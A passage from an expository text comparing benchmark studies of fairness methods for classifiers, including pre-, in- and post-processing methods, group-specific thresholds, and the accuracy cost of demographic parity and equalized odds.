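None of the broad comparisons published between 2018 and 2025 found a method that beats the others on every dataset. Some favoured a particular method, but the method differed between studies. The HSIC penalty ranked first in one benchmark. In another, a threshold rule was among the best methods when evaluated on decisions and among the worst when evaluated on risk scores. Adversarial debiasing ranked well in a 2025 comparison, two years after other researchers had found it hard to control. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in how the studies set up their tests.

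### The first comparisons, 2018 to 2022

Friedler and colleagues released their comparison in 2018 and published it the following year. They tested the disparate impact remover, the prejudice remover, the covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues, and a 2010 method by Calders and Verwer. The last of these trains a separate naive Bayes model for each group, which treats each feature as a separate piece of evidence about the label. It then measures the gap in selection rates, adjusts the models' probabilities slightly to shrink the gap, and repeats. Friedler and colleagues compared these methods with four ordinary algorithms that had no fairness method. Besides the firefighters' exam and the census data, they used 1,000 German credit records and two versions of ProPublica's data on defendants in Broward County. The task was to predict rearrest within two years, for any crime in one version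 (6,167 people) and for a violent crime in the other (4,010 people).

No method was both more accurate and closer to parity than the others on all five datasets. Results also varied widely between random splits. This is unsurprising on the firefighter data, where the test set is a third of 118 people, or 39, and one changed decision shifts accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points. But Friedler and colleagues also found wide variation on Adult, where the test set has about 10,000 people. With sex as the sensitive attribute, the covariance constraint offered perhaps the best balance on Adult between accuracy and the disparate impact ratio, but its ratio varied so much over the ten splits that they thought it might be a less desirable choice. They advised researchers to stop reporting results from a single split.

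Friedler and colleagues also asked whether the choice of fairness measure matters. For a fixed dataset and method, they computed many measures on every split and parameter setting and checked which ones rose and fell together. The measures formed two clusters, one based on selection rates, such as the disparate impact ratio, and the other based on each group's error rates. Accuracy moved with the error-rate cluster, so they suggested that the trade-off between accuracy and fairness mainly concerns selection rates. This suggestion needs some caution because they displayed the pattern for only two pairs of dataset and method. Some of their error-rate measures also average the groups' rates instead of comparing them, so those measures would follow accuracy whatever happened to the gap between groups.

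Data preparation also affected the results. When Friedler and colleagues reduced race to "white" and "not white" before applying the disparate impact remover, support vector machines trained on the repaired data were consistently more accurate than those trained with the full set of categories. They suspected that the repair, which works within each group, loses less information when the groups are large. The accuracy of most other base models hardly changed.

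A team at the credit-data company Experian then tried to remove one arbitrary choice from such comparisons, the decision threshold. Jones, Hickey and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics and methods for a systematic comparison of fairness-aware machine learning algorithms*, tested 28 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method, counting the unconstrained ones, and left out post-processing. They scored each combination at every threshold τ and every strength λ of the fairness method. Averaging the predictive scores gives K_p, averaging the fairness scores gives K_f, and the "fair efficiency" is the harmonic mean of the two:

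Θ = 2 × K_p × K_f / (K_p + K_f)

A harmonic mean penalizes lopsided results. With K_p = 0.9 and K_f = 0.3 it is 0.45, while the ordinary average would be 0.60. However, this single number also counts thresholds nobody would use. A threshold of zero accepts everybody and so has a perfect disparate impact ratio, which raises K_f for every method.

Jones and colleagues used three real datasets and four synthetic ones in which they could control where the unfairness came from. In one synthetic dataset, group membership directly changes a person's chance of a positive label, while in another it does so only through features whose values differ between groups. Their unconstrained models were usually not close enough to parity, and fairness methods could fix this without a material loss of predictive power. But how well a given method did depended on the dataset, including how unfair the data were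 initially and how the features correlated with group membership.

*Through the Data Management Lens* (2022), by the database researchers Islam, Fariha and colleagues, was the widest of the early studies. It evaluated 13 fairness methods in 18 variants on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, using logistic regression wherever a method needed a base model. Five methods were pre-processing, five in-processing and three post-processing. Some of the methods use a causal model, meaning a set of assumptions about which attributes influence which others, to separate the direct effect of sex on income from effects that pass through education or occupation.

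Every method improved the fairness measure it targeted, but its effects on other measures were hard to predict, and no method was best overall. This partly conflicts with Friedler and colleagues' finding that measures move together, but the two results concern different comparisons. Measures can rise and fall together as one method's settings vary on one dataset, yet diverge when a developer switches to another method or dataset.

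Islam and colleagues also attributed some of the differences in accuracy to the model that the methods start from. On Adult, logistic regression has nearly equal error rates for men and women but very unequal selection rates. Methods that aim at demographic parity therefore had to move the decision boundary a long way, and they lost much more accuracy than methods that aim at equalized odds, which had little to correct. On COMPAS and German Credit, the unconstrained model violated the two conditions by more similar amounts, and the accuracy losses were also more similar. Averaging accuracy across the datasets would thus make equalized-odds methods look better designed, when they only needed smaller corrections on Adult.

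Post-processing did worst on accuracy, averaging 2–5% lower than pre- and in-processing methods with the same target. The equalized odds method that Islam and colleagues ran changes finished decisions using only the decision and the group, which requires random changes like the one-in-eleven coin flips described earlier. Another of the three post-processing methods also flips decisions for random people. A rule that uses the scores can confine its changes to borderline cases, so this result is weak evidence about thresholds set on scores, which Cruz and Hardt later tested directly.

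The methods ranked differently on speed and sensitivity to the base model. Post-processing was generally the fastest stage, although a few simple methods from other stages, such as reweighing by resampling, matched or beat it. The running time of several pre-processing methods appeared to grow exponentially with the number of attributes, and the causal methods were especially slow. Post-processing was also the least sensitive to the base model. When Islam and colleagues paired the methods with five algorithms, the balance between accuracy and fairness shifted noticeably for pre-processing methods but only slightly for post-processing ones.

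They then deliberately corrupted the COMPAS training data in three ways. In one version they swapped people's ages with their numbers of prior convictions, in another they distorted both values, and in a third they deleted race and the outcome and filled the gaps with standard software. The errors affected half of the African-American defendants and 10% of the others. Accuracy usually fell by 5–10% for pre- and in-processing methods. Among these, methods for demographic parity mostly stayed within 5% of their earlier fairness score, whereas those that equalise error rates lost 8–20%, because they depend on correct labels and predictions. Post-processing ignores the features, so the first two kinds of error barely changed its fairness scores. The third reduced its accuracy by 2–5% and its fairness by 5–10%. These errors were severe and uneven across groups, and milder ones might not separate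 the methods so clearly.

Islam and colleagues also retrained the classifiers on different parts of the data and found little variation apart from a few outliers, contrary to what Friedler and colleagues had reported.

### Larger benchmarks, 2023 to 2025

By 2023, Han and colleagues had run 45,079 experiments, using 14,428 hours of GPU time. Redoing old work under common conditions was worthwhile because the accuracy reported in five earlier papers differed by as much as 0.17 on Adult and 0.09 on German Credit.

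Han and colleagues restricted the benchmark to in-processing methods for neural networks, with two groups at a time. They compared gap regularisation, the prejudice remover, HSIC, adversarial debiasing and LAFTR on ten tabular datasets and four sets of face images. To put all 14 datasets in one plot, they divided each method's accuracy and fairness violation by those of the unconstrained model on the same dataset. The unconstrained model is therefore at (1, 1), and a method at 0.98 for accuracy and 0.40 for violation has kept 98% of the accuracy and 40% of the violation. This scale works badly for datasets where the unconstrained model has almost no violation, since a trivial change can double a violation of a fraction of a percentage point.

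HSIC had the best overall trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Han and colleagues remarked that it had not been a popular baseline before. It did particularly well on tabular data and less well on images, where both its accuracy and its fairness were worse relative to the other methods. The ranking covers one family of methods and one kind of parity, assessed with demographic parity and a related measure, the area between the two groups' cumulative score distributions. HSIC's strong result fits with its design, which can detect differences between groups that gap regularisation misses.

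For most methods, a larger weight on fairness reliably produced a smaller gap. With adversarial debiasing, however, raising the weight had no dependable effect, and the results were scattered over the plot with no visible trade-off curve. A developer who needs a gap below 0.05 could train many such models and still not know which setting to try next.

Han and colleagues also tracked the models during training. On tabular and image data, accuracy stabilized, but the fairness measures varied much more from run to run. LAFTR was the steadiest method. If the fairness gap is still fluctuating when training ends, a method's rank depends partly on when the researcher stopped. Han and colleagues found that it helped to cut the learning rate (the size of each training step) by a factor of ten every 50 steps and to stop when it fell below 0.00001.

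Defrance and colleagues asked how the ranking of methods changes with the developer's requirements, rather than which method is best on each dataset. They tested ten methods (four pre-processing, five in-processing and one post-processing) on data from the American Community Survey, a large yearly census survey. Their detailed results are for predicting which of 1.14 million people have public health insurance, with sex, age and race as sensitive attributes. They ran each method at a range of fairness strengths on five random splits of the data, then set a cap on the fairness violation and recorded each method's best performance under that cap.

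The comparison defined groups in three ways. The binary format has only two groups, the parallel format checks each sensitive attribute separately and takes the worst result, and the intersectional format checks every combination of attributes, such as older Black women. The unconstrained model's violation of demographic parity, measured on its scores as a relative departure from the overall average, was 0.046 in the binary format, 0.17 in the parallel format and 0.48 in the intersectional format. The model and population were the same each time, so the tenfold difference between the binary and intersectional formats came from using finer groups. In the binary format, many methods matched the unconstrained model's performance because there was so little disparity to correct.

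The kind of output made an even bigger difference. Some users need a yes or no, while others, such as a loan officer who makes the final decision, want the score. The next table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the yes-or-no decisions under demographic parity in the parallel format. "None" means that no setting of the method met the cap. The unconstrained model had an accuracy of 78.8% and a violation of 0.50.

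| Method | Violation at most 0.10 | At most 0.30 | At most 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group thresholds with slack | 77.5 | 78.3 | 78.9 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 49.6 | 72.3 | 72.3 |
| Prejudice remover | none | none | 78.9 |
| Two penalties from the fairret software | none | none | 78.9 |
| LAFTR | none | none | 78.6 |
| Feature repair | none | none | 78.9 |
| Label flipping | none | none | 78.9 |
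| Resampling | none | none | 78.8 |
| Learned fair representations | none | none | none |

Under the loosest cap, a method's violation only has to be no higher than the unconstrained model's, and eight of the ten methods are within 0.3 points of one another in accuracy. Only two methods meet the tighter caps. The threshold rule, Cruz and Hardt's post-processing with adjustable slack, lost 1.3 points of accuracy in reducing the violation from 0.50 to 0.10. Exponentiated gradient also met the tightest cap, but its accuracy there was no better than a coin toss and varied widely between splits.

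When Defrance and colleagues evaluated the outputs as risk scores, using the area under the ROC curve, the ranking of methods reversed. The unconstrained model scored 81.2%. One of the fairret penalties, which pushes the scores towards the nearest set that satisfies parity, did not reduce this under any cap. The threshold rule fell to about 70%, and exponentiated gradient to 71% at best, even under caps that required no improvement in fairness.

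Part of this fall is probably mechanical. Both methods return decisions of 0 or 1, so their ROC curve has a single point between its two corners. The area under such a curve is

(1 + true positive rate − false positive rate) / 2

which is 0.70 for a classifier with rates of 0.6 and 0.2, however good the scores behind it were. A developer who applies thresholds still has the original scores and could show those to the loan officer. But they would carry the original gap. The penalties have the opposite weakness, because equal average scores don't guarantee equal selection rates.

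On the census data, pre-processing methods also had trouble reaching very low violations, even at full strength. Learned fair representations reached them for the finer group formats when Defrance and colleagues measured scores, but the area under the curve dropped to 63%. Some methods reduced violations of conditions they were not designed for. LAFTR and the prejudice remover cannot target equal opportunity in this software, but in some formats both reduced its violation with a modest loss of performance. Defrance and colleagues acknowledged that a method's chance of meeting a cap in the table depends on how many strengths the researcher tried. A "none" may sometimes mean that nobody tried the right setting.

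The benchmark with the most datasets is FairGround, a collection with software for loading and preparing the data. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) compared seven methods and an unconstrained logistic regression on 44 datasets, ranging in size from 118 records to 3.2 million. Where a dataset had fewer than four sensitive attributes, they also tested each pair of attributes together, which brought the total to 136 scenarios. With five random splits for each scenario, they trained 8 × 136 × 5 = 5,440 models.

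Two of the seven methods are new here. The meta-algorithm of Celis and colleagues rewrites many parity conditions, including predictive parity, in one linear form and solves the resulting optimisation problem. GerryFair, by Kearns and colleagues, looks for fairness violations in subgroups defined by several attributes, such as Black women. The other five are learned fair representations, the disparate impact remover, adversarial debiasing, the grid search of Agarwal and colleagues, and group-specific thresholds.

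Simson and colleagues subtracted the unconstrained model's score from each method's score on the same split, for two measures of performance and for violations of demographic parity and equalized odds. A large share of the differences was 0.01 or less in either direction. On a test set of 2,000 people, a 0.01 change in plain accuracy is 20 decisions. Simson and colleagues read these cases as scenarios in which popular fairness methods don't work. Another possible reason for the small differences is that some of the unconstrained models were already close to parity, as in the binary census example. Where the differences were larger, smaller violations usually came with worse predictions.

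Learned fair representations, grid search and adversarial debiasing tended to rank well, but their ranks varied considerably between scenarios, and none consistently beat the rest. Some runs produced no usable model. Learned fair representations sometimes failed to converge or left only one label in the training data, and other runs exceeded the time limit. An average rank calculated only from the successful runs would overstate the performance of a method that fails on the hard cases.

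Learned fair representations did well in one benchmark but came last in the census results, and differences between the benchmarks may explain why. Simson and colleagues reduced all features to numbers and all sensitive attributes to two groups, and compared each method with logistic regression. Defrance and colleagues used a neural network and looked for the best performance under a cap. A method that sacrifices a lot of accuracy to close the gap may well rank near the top by gap and near the bottom under a cap. Adversarial debiasing fits this explanation, since Simson and colleagues noted its sharp trade-offs between fairness and performance. They presented their results as an illustration of what the collection makes possible, not as a definitive ranking.

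### Do combinations of methods do better?

If no single method wins, a developer might combine several, for example by repairing the data, training with a constraint and then adjusting the decisions. Ghai, Mishra and Mueller (2022), in *Cascaded Debiasing*, tested this with two pre-processing, four in-processing and three post-processing methods. They compared 60 set-ups, made up of the nine single methods, 26 pairs and 24 triples of methods from different stages, and an unconstrained logistic regression. They ran each set-up on Adult, German Credit, COMPAS and a Portuguese bank marketing dataset, with three random splits each, and scored it on nine fairness measures, accuracy and the F1 score (which combines the share of accepted people who are truly positive with the true positive rate).

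Combinations of methods were generally fairer but less accurate than single methods. There were many exceptions, and adding a method sometimes worsened fairness scores or did not reduce accuracy. Combinations of more methods were more likely to achieve both a high F1 score and high fairness.

Ghai and colleagues left every method at its default settings, so their results suggest but don't establish that combining methods helps. A single method at double strength might have reached the same fairness gap at the same accuracy. In that case, adding the second method had the same effect as strengthening the first. To show a gain from combining, a study has to vary the strength of each method and compare whole fairness-accuracy curves.

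Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, combined two of their own methods on a small scale. Both are for tasks with more than two classes. The in-processing method resembles exponentiated gradient. The post-processing method adjusts a finished model's predicted probabilities and doesn't need to know a new person's group. They trained with the in-processing method until the fairness violation fell below a set level, then used post-processing to reduce it further. For demographic parity, they tried levels of 0.10 and 0.05. They used income data from the American Community Survey and data from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam.

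The curve for in-processing and post-processing combined generally fell between the curves for each method alone, though in a few cases it was slightly better. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to the fact that in-processing changes what the model learns, whereas post-processing only adjusts its outputs and so cannot add to the correction in-processing has made. They also proved that, with enough data and good enough training, both methods approach the same best possible frontier. This suggests that when each method is already close to the frontier, combining them can bring almost no improvement.

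The experiment covers two datasets and one pair of methods that share a design, so it doesn't show whether unrelated methods could compensate for each other's flaws. For example, repairing error-filled training data and then setting thresholds addresses two separate problems. The evidence so far gives developers little reason to expect a better frontier from combining methods, although adding a second may be a convenient way to reach a smaller gap when the first has no adjustable strength.

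### Why the best method depends on the problem

The comparisons agree that fairness methods usually reduce the violation they target, and that the size of the reduction and the accuracy lost depend on the data. They disagree about nearly everything needed to rank the methods in general. Islam and colleagues found post-processing to be the least accurate stage, while Defrance and colleagues found that it kept the most accuracy under a tight cap on decisions. Friedler and colleagues found that results shifted from split to split, while Islam and colleagues found mostly stable results, although all three of their data sources also appear in the Friedler study. These results can all be correct because each team chose its own method versions, settings and measures.

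Counting wins across studies is also misleading, because the studies share datasets, above all Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. A method that suits Adult can win in several studies on what amounts to one piece of evidence. The studies differ in which methods they compare, too. HSIC beat four other kinds of in-processing method, but neither Defrance and colleagues nor Simson and colleagues included it, so it is unclear from these benchmarks whether it would beat the threshold rule on census decisions.

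A developer can rule out some methods before comparing their rankings. A lender that doesn't know new applicants' groups can't use a method that needs them to make predictions, and a lender that can't retrain a model it bought can't use a method that changes training. A method that only balances the training labels doesn't directly target equalized odds. If a person needs to read the score, a rule that outputs only decisions won't work, however accurate it is.

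Among the methods that remain, the ranking still depends on the cap on violation. In the census table, a developer who can accept a violation of 0.50 can choose almost any method, while one who needs to stay within 0.30 has two candidates, which differ by six points of accuracy. A ranking averaged over both caps would not be accurate for either. Defrance and colleagues therefore advise choosing the group format, parity condition and output type first, then comparing methods only at the level of violation acceptable for the application.

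## Does setting a separate threshold for each group match more complex methods?

The threshold rule that kept the most accuracy under a tight cap in the census comparison is one of the oldest and simplest fairness methods. Hardt and colleagues proposed it in 2016, and hundreds of later papers offered more complex methods as improvements. Cruz and Hardt tested a sample of those methods by training about 11,000 models. For equalized odds on tabular data, setting group thresholds on the scores of one accurate model matched or beat every other model they trained. Most later evidence supports this result, but it depends on good scores and on the decision maker being allowed to use each person's group.

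### Two errors in the earlier comparisons

Cruz and Hardt attributed the apparent progress to two common errors. One is comparing methods at different levels of slack. Pre- and in-processing methods usually satisfy equalized odds only approximately, but researchers usually ran the threshold rule at exact parity because popular software had no efficient procedure for approximate parity. In the example of 2,000 people, exact equalized odds lowers accuracy from 0.83 to 0.79. A competing method with an accuracy of 0.80 and a violation of 0.05 looks better, but the threshold rule reaches 0.81 when allowed the same violation.

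The other error is to compare methods that start from different base models. Suppose a researcher trains gradient boosting with a fairness constraint and gets an accuracy of 0.82, then applies group thresholds to a logistic regression and gets 0.80. If the unconstrained models would have reached 0.83 and 0.81, each method lowered accuracy by one percentage point, and the two-point gap between the results comes entirely from the learning algorithms.

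The linear program described earlier solves the slack problem, since it finds the best thresholds for any slack. The base model is harder to equalize, because a method that builds parity into training never produces an unconstrained version of its model. Cruz and Hardt recover one from the constrained model itself, with a procedure they call unprocessing:

1. Take the constrained model's risk scores and ignore its decisions.
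2. On the validation set, choose the threshold in each group that gives the lowest loss, with no limit on the violation.
3. Record the accuracy of the resulting classifier, which estimates what the model could achieve without the constraint.

Suppose a method narrows a gap by making the model subtract 0.1 from the score of everyone in group A. Setting the threshold at 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B undoes this completely. But thresholds can't correct a changed order of scores within a group, so if a fairness method has made the model worse at separating likely from unlikely positives, the model stays inaccurate after unprocessing.

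Unprocessing barely changes a model trained without a fairness constraint. Such a model's scores are usually close to calibrated within each group, and Cruz and Hardt prove that the best threshold for scores calibrated this way depends only on the weights given to false positives and false negatives, so it is the same for all groups.

On the census income data, models trained with exponentiated gradient or FairGBM initially had little or no overlap with the unconstrained models on the plot of accuracy against fairness violation. After unprocessing, the two sets occupied the same region. Post-processing the unconstrained models moved them to where the constrained ones had been. The constraints had therefore mostly changed the decisions and left the information in the scores intact.

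### The experiment

Cruz and Hardt took five prediction tasks from folktables, a software package that draws on the 2018 American Community Survey. They ran each task with the four largest racial categories (White, Black, Asian and Other) and again with only White and Black people. In the eleventh scenario, the task was to predict which people in the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS) use medical services at least ten times a year.

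In each scenario, they trained 20 pairings of base model and fairness method with 50 random settings each, then unprocessed all 1,000 models. They picked the model with the highest validation accuracy, regardless of its violation. They then solved the linear program on that model's scores for every slack from zero to the model's violation, in steps of 0.01. For the income task with four groups, the violation was 0.38, so one trained model yielded about 39 classifiers. They compared these classifiers with the 1,000 original models on the test data.

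In all 11 scenarios, the thresholded versions of the one selected model matched or beat every other model at every level of violation. "Matched" means within a 95% confidence interval, which Cruz and Hardt computed by repeatedly resampling the test set. The intervals are narrow on the census data. The income test set has about 320,000 people, so the sampling error in an accuracy near 0.8 is roughly 0.14 percentage points either way. The MEPS test set has 15,675 people, which raises the error to about 0.6 points. Results also varied most on MEPS, so another model could have been slightly better there without the difference being detected.

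Some scenarios also had little unfairness to correct. With two racial groups, the most accurate model already had a violation below 0.1 on four of the five census tasks, and below 0.01 on two. The four-group versions are a better test, and they showed the same pattern.

Among the other methods, exponentiated gradient and FairGBM had the best trade-offs. The correlation remover and learned fair representations did poorly, and the latter reached small violations only with a large loss of accuracy. Cruz and Hardt could only test methods with usable open-source code, and they did not test adversarial debiasing, reweighing or the HSIC penalty that did best in the benchmark of Han and colleagues.

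The model they selected was not always an ordinary unconstrained one.

| Census task | People in the dataset | Pipeline with the most accurate scores |
|---|---|---|
| Household income | 1.6 million | gradient boosting alone |
| Public health insurance | 1.1 million | gradient boosting alone |
| Commuting time | 1.4 million | correlation remover, then gradient boosting |
| Employment | 2.3 million | correlation remover, then gradient boosting |
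| Change of address | 0.6 million | grid search around gradient boosting |

On three of the five tasks, the best scores came from a pipeline that included a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt infer that such a method helps by finding more accurate scores, and suggest its extra computation may be one reason. They also cite research in which fairness constraints improved learning from noisy labels.

Chance could also explain these results. Six of the 20 pairings used gradient boosting, and only one of those six had no fairness method. If all six were equally good, the one without a fairness method would come first in about one task in six, but it came first in two of five. The table is therefore weak evidence that fairness methods improve scores.

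The experiment supports searching widely for the most accurate scores, including those from fairness pipelines, and then setting group thresholds. It provides less direct support for training only unconstrained models, because on three tasks the best-performing thresholds were not set on an unconstrained model.

Setting a separate threshold for each group takes much less computing time than some methods, but only a little less than others. Solving for the thresholds usually took a few seconds once the model had scored the validation data. Exponentiated gradient and grid search took ten to a hundred times as long as their base gradient boosting model, and they were given 64 gigabytes of memory, while other methods were given at least 16. FairGBM added only a little to the base model's training time, and the pre-processing methods stayed within the same order of magnitude. The whole experiment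 used 20,526 hours of processor time. The median job finished in about 10 minutes, but a few very slow methods raised the average to 112 minutes.

### Why thresholds can be enough

Hardt and colleagues had given a theoretical reason to expect this result seven years earlier. A score is Bayes optimal if it equals the true probability of a positive label given everything the data record about a person, including their group. The argument starts with any classifier that satisfies equalized odds. Each person then receives the decision that the classifier would make on the features of another person, picked at random from those with the same group and the same Bayes optimal score.

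Among people with the same group and score, the features contain no further information about the label. The swap therefore leaves every group's true and false positive rates unchanged, so the new rule is exactly as accurate and as fair as the old one, even though it uses only the score and group. This means no method, at any stage, can do better than the best rule that uses only the score and group. Hardt and colleagues show that this rule consists of a separate threshold for each group, with some randomisation where exact equalized odds requires it.

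Real scores are only estimates, so they also proved a version for imperfect ones (Theorem 4.5 in the conference paper):

loss of the thresholded rule ≤ loss of the best fair rule + 2√2 × d

Here d measures how far the real score is from the Bayes optimal one. It is the largest difference between the two scores in the share of people above a threshold, among people with the same group and true label, over all groups, labels and thresholds. If d is 0.01 and no error has a loss above 1, the thresholded rule is at most 2.8 percentage points worse than the best possible.

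This guarantee is loose, since many of the compared methods differ by less than the bound. Nobody can calculate d for a real dataset, because the Bayes optimal score is unknown. The theorem makes Cruz and Hardt's finding plausible but doesn't prove it. They think gradient boosting comes close to the optimal score on large tables, but warn that it may be further away on smaller datasets such as MEPS.

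The argument extends beyond equalized odds because the swap preserves any condition that depends only on decisions, labels and groups, including demographic parity. But Cruz and Hardt tested only equalized odds in their experiment. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* used mixtures of group thresholds to satisfy approximate demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity at once on COMPAS and census income data, with an accuracy loss close to the smallest possible. It also found that threshold estimates can be very sensitive to noise, and that on small samples there may be no thresholds that meet all the conditions.

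### When thresholds fail

In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017), Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues constructed cases in which correcting a model after training works very badly. In one case, half of all people have a positive label, and the data contain only the sensitive attribute and one other feature, both binary. When the parameter in their construction is set to 0.1, the attribute matches the label for 90% of people and the feature matches it for 80%.

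When the feature and the group attribute disagree, the attribute is more often correct. The classifier with the fewest errors therefore accepts everyone in group 1 and rejects everyone in group 0, with an accuracy of 0.9. Post-processing that uses only this decision and the group can't distinguish between people in the same group. To equalize the error rates, it has to accept both groups at the same rate, which lowers accuracy to 0.5, no better than guessing. By contrast, a classifier that uses only the feature satisfies equalized odds with an accuracy of 0.8.

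The problem here is that the classifier has thrown away its probabilities. These are the true probabilities of a positive label in the example:

| | Feature is 1 | Feature is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Group 0 | 0.31 | 0.03 |

With these as scores, a threshold of 0.8 for group 1 and 0.2 for group 0 accepts exactly the people whose feature is 1. Post-processing then finds the fair classifier with an accuracy of 0.8. The example shows the risk of post-processing finished decisions, as the equalized odds method tested by Islam and colleagues did, and of using scores from training that rewards only correct decisions.

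The problem in Woodworth and colleagues' other example is harder to avoid. The example restricts the model to a simple form, such as a linear model with very few inputs. If only one input is allowed, the best choice is the sensitive attribute, so the scores contain no other information for a threshold to use. Correcting the scores gives a constant prediction with a squared error of 0.25, while a fair model that used the other feature would have had an error of at most 0.16.

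Woodworth and colleagues concluded that training generally has to take parity into account. They proposed constraining the training first and then correcting the result on a separate sample. Cruz and Hardt acknowledge Woodworth and colleagues' examples and report that nothing like them appeared among their 11,000 models. But the best-performing models all used gradient boosting, which can use every feature. A bank's five-input scorecard would be closer to Woodworth and colleagues' restricted model, so the experiment is weaker evidence that separate thresholds would be enough for it.

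### Results that seem to disagree

In the FairGround benchmark, Simson and colleagues named learned fair representations, grid search and adversarial debiasing as methods that tended to rank well, but not group thresholds. The set-up explains much of the apparent conflict with Cruz and Hardt. Simson and colleagues applied group thresholds to a logistic regression, while some of the in-processing methods trained their own models, so the base models differed.

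The performance gap between logistic regression and gradient boosting depends on the data. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) compared the two without any fairness method. On loans to farm businesses, the area under the ROC curve was 0.73 for logistic regression and 0.94 for gradient boosting. On law school and consumer loan data, the two were within 0.01 of each other.

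FairGround also has only one model per method on each split, so each method contributed a single point instead of a frontier, and a method that aims for exact parity was compared with others that stop short of it. Simson and colleagues measured performance by F1 score and balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates. Thresholds that maximise plain accuracy are not the best for either measure, particularly when positives are rare. FairGround's ranking may still be useful to someone who plans to run each method once at a fixed setting, but it provides little evidence about which method has the best frontier.

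*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) poses a more direct challenge, comparing its new training penalty with equalized odds post-processing on the Adult data.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|
| New penalty | 83.3% | 2.3 points |
| Post-processing | 80.3% | 2.1 points |

The penalty gives three points higher accuracy at nearly the same gap, well beyond the reported variation of less than one point for each method. But the comparison has only one setting for each method, and the unconstrained accuracy behind each number matters a great deal. If the penalty happened to produce better scores, Cruz and Hardt's procedure would select that model and set thresholds on it. The result would count against them only if those thresholds still did worse than the penalised model, which a comparison with a separately trained baseline can't show.

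Other recent work supports correction after training. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) presents a method that learns an offset to add to an existing model's predictions. On Adult, German Credit and COMPAS, its trade-off between fairness and accuracy was nearly identical to that of adversarial debiasing, which requires training the model itself. Like separate group thresholds, the offset leaves the original model unchanged, though it is not a threshold rule.

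*Where to Intervene?* (2026) repeated the comparison between stages on synthetic data generated under differential privacy, which adds noise to limit how much any individual's record influences the output. Post-processing gave better trade-offs than pre- and in-processing, which performed poorly because of the distortions in the synthetic data. The post-processing methods used real held-out data to set their rules, which could have given them an unfair advantage, but they still gave better trade-offs when that data also had to meet the privacy requirement.

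Narla's main experiment compared group thresholds with no intervention in eight evaluations, from criminal justice to education. Thresholds narrowed the demographic parity gap in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and dataset where it started above 0.2, but widened it in 3 of the 4 where it started below 0.05. All five failures at large gaps came from tiny groups or from thresholds fitted on the training data, and they disappeared when Narla corrected these problems. The study doesn't include pre- or in-processing methods, so it can't show whether any of them would have done better.

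In a comparison on consumer loans, with income quartile as the sensitive attribute, the intervention both imposed a parity condition and changed the objective. The gradient boosting model originally predicted default for under 4% of borrowers. After the intervention, it predicted default for about 40% in every quartile, twice the actual default rate. The software had chosen thresholds that maximise balanced accuracy, whereas the original model used the standard threshold. Narla notes that separating the effects of the two changes would require an unconstrained model with thresholds chosen for balanced accuracy. Unprocessing with balanced accuracy as the objective would supply that baseline.

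### Decision makers who cannot use the group

*Fairness Theatre* (2026) studied a large Canadian college that could not retrain the model behind its early warning system. A vendor's automated platform had chosen the algorithm, and the resulting risk assessments shaped advisors' caseloads. The researchers built a replica of the model and applied six methods that adjust only its outputs. Most of these needed each student's demographic group and actual outcome as well as the score.

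The main practical limit of separate thresholds is that applying them requires knowing each new person's group, which reweighing, penalties and exponentiated gradient do not require. Separate thresholds can also be illegal. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, or to "use different cutoff scores", on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Group thresholds are the kind of adjustment this provision describes, though whether a particular model's score counts as such a test is a legal question. Lending and other fields have their own rules, so group thresholds that are lawful in one setting may be unlawful in another.

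Cruz and Hardt's result doesn't apply to someone who isn't allowed to use group membership in decisions. Hardt and colleagues' theorem compares group thresholds with every possible rule, including rules that ignore the group, and thresholds perform best partly because they use this extra information. Without it, the choice is among methods whose decisions depend on the features alone.

Zhang and colleagues worked out what the best such classifier looks like. It replaces the person's actual group with the probability that someone with their features belongs to it. For two classes, two groups of equal size and demographic parity, their formula reduces to

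accept if P(Y = 1 | x) > 1/2 + (μ/2) × (2p − 1)

where x stands for the person's features, p is the probability that a person with those features is in group A, and μ is the strength of the correction. With μ = 0.22, someone who is certainly in A faces a threshold of 0.61, and someone who is certainly in B faces 0.39. These are the cut-offs from the earlier exponentiated gradient example. If the features reveal nothing about the group, p is 0.5 for everyone and the threshold stays at 0.5, so the rule can't correct anything.

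When p is between 0 and 1, the rule penalises members of B who resemble members of A. A member of B with p = 0.9 faces a threshold of 0.59, compared with 0.39 under group thresholds, even though the correction is supposed to help B. The rule also needs a good estimate of p, so its training data must record group membership. Its frontier can't be better than that of group thresholds, because any rule that doesn't use group membership can still be applied when membership is available.

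In a middle case, people report their group through a privacy mechanism that sometimes changes the answer at random. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) shows that running the usual correction on these noisy reports doesn't guarantee equalized odds for the true groups. Each reported group mixes people from the true groups, whose error rates differ under the original model, so equalizing rates between the reported groups can leave them unequal between the true groups. The proposed fix is to train the original model on the features alone, so that its error rates in the true groups can be estimated from the noisy reports. A modified linear program then uses those estimates to choose how often to accept people in each reported group.

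## How much accuracy does parity cost?

Applying a separate threshold to each group's scores comes close to the best available trade-off between accuracy and parity if the scores are good, but even the best trade-off may lower accuracy considerably. In some studies fairness methods usually lowered accuracy, while in others parity reduced it very little. The loss depends on the parity condition, how far the groups' base rates differ, and how well the features predict the label. Accuracy here means agreement with the recorded labels, which may be biased.

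### The minimum number of errors

For the 2,000 people of the running example, demographic parity rules out a perfect predictor, which would select 50% of group A and 20% of group B. If both groups must have the selection rate s, the classifier accepts 1,000s people in each, and its errors number at least

|500 − 1,000s| + |200 − 1,000s| ≥ 300

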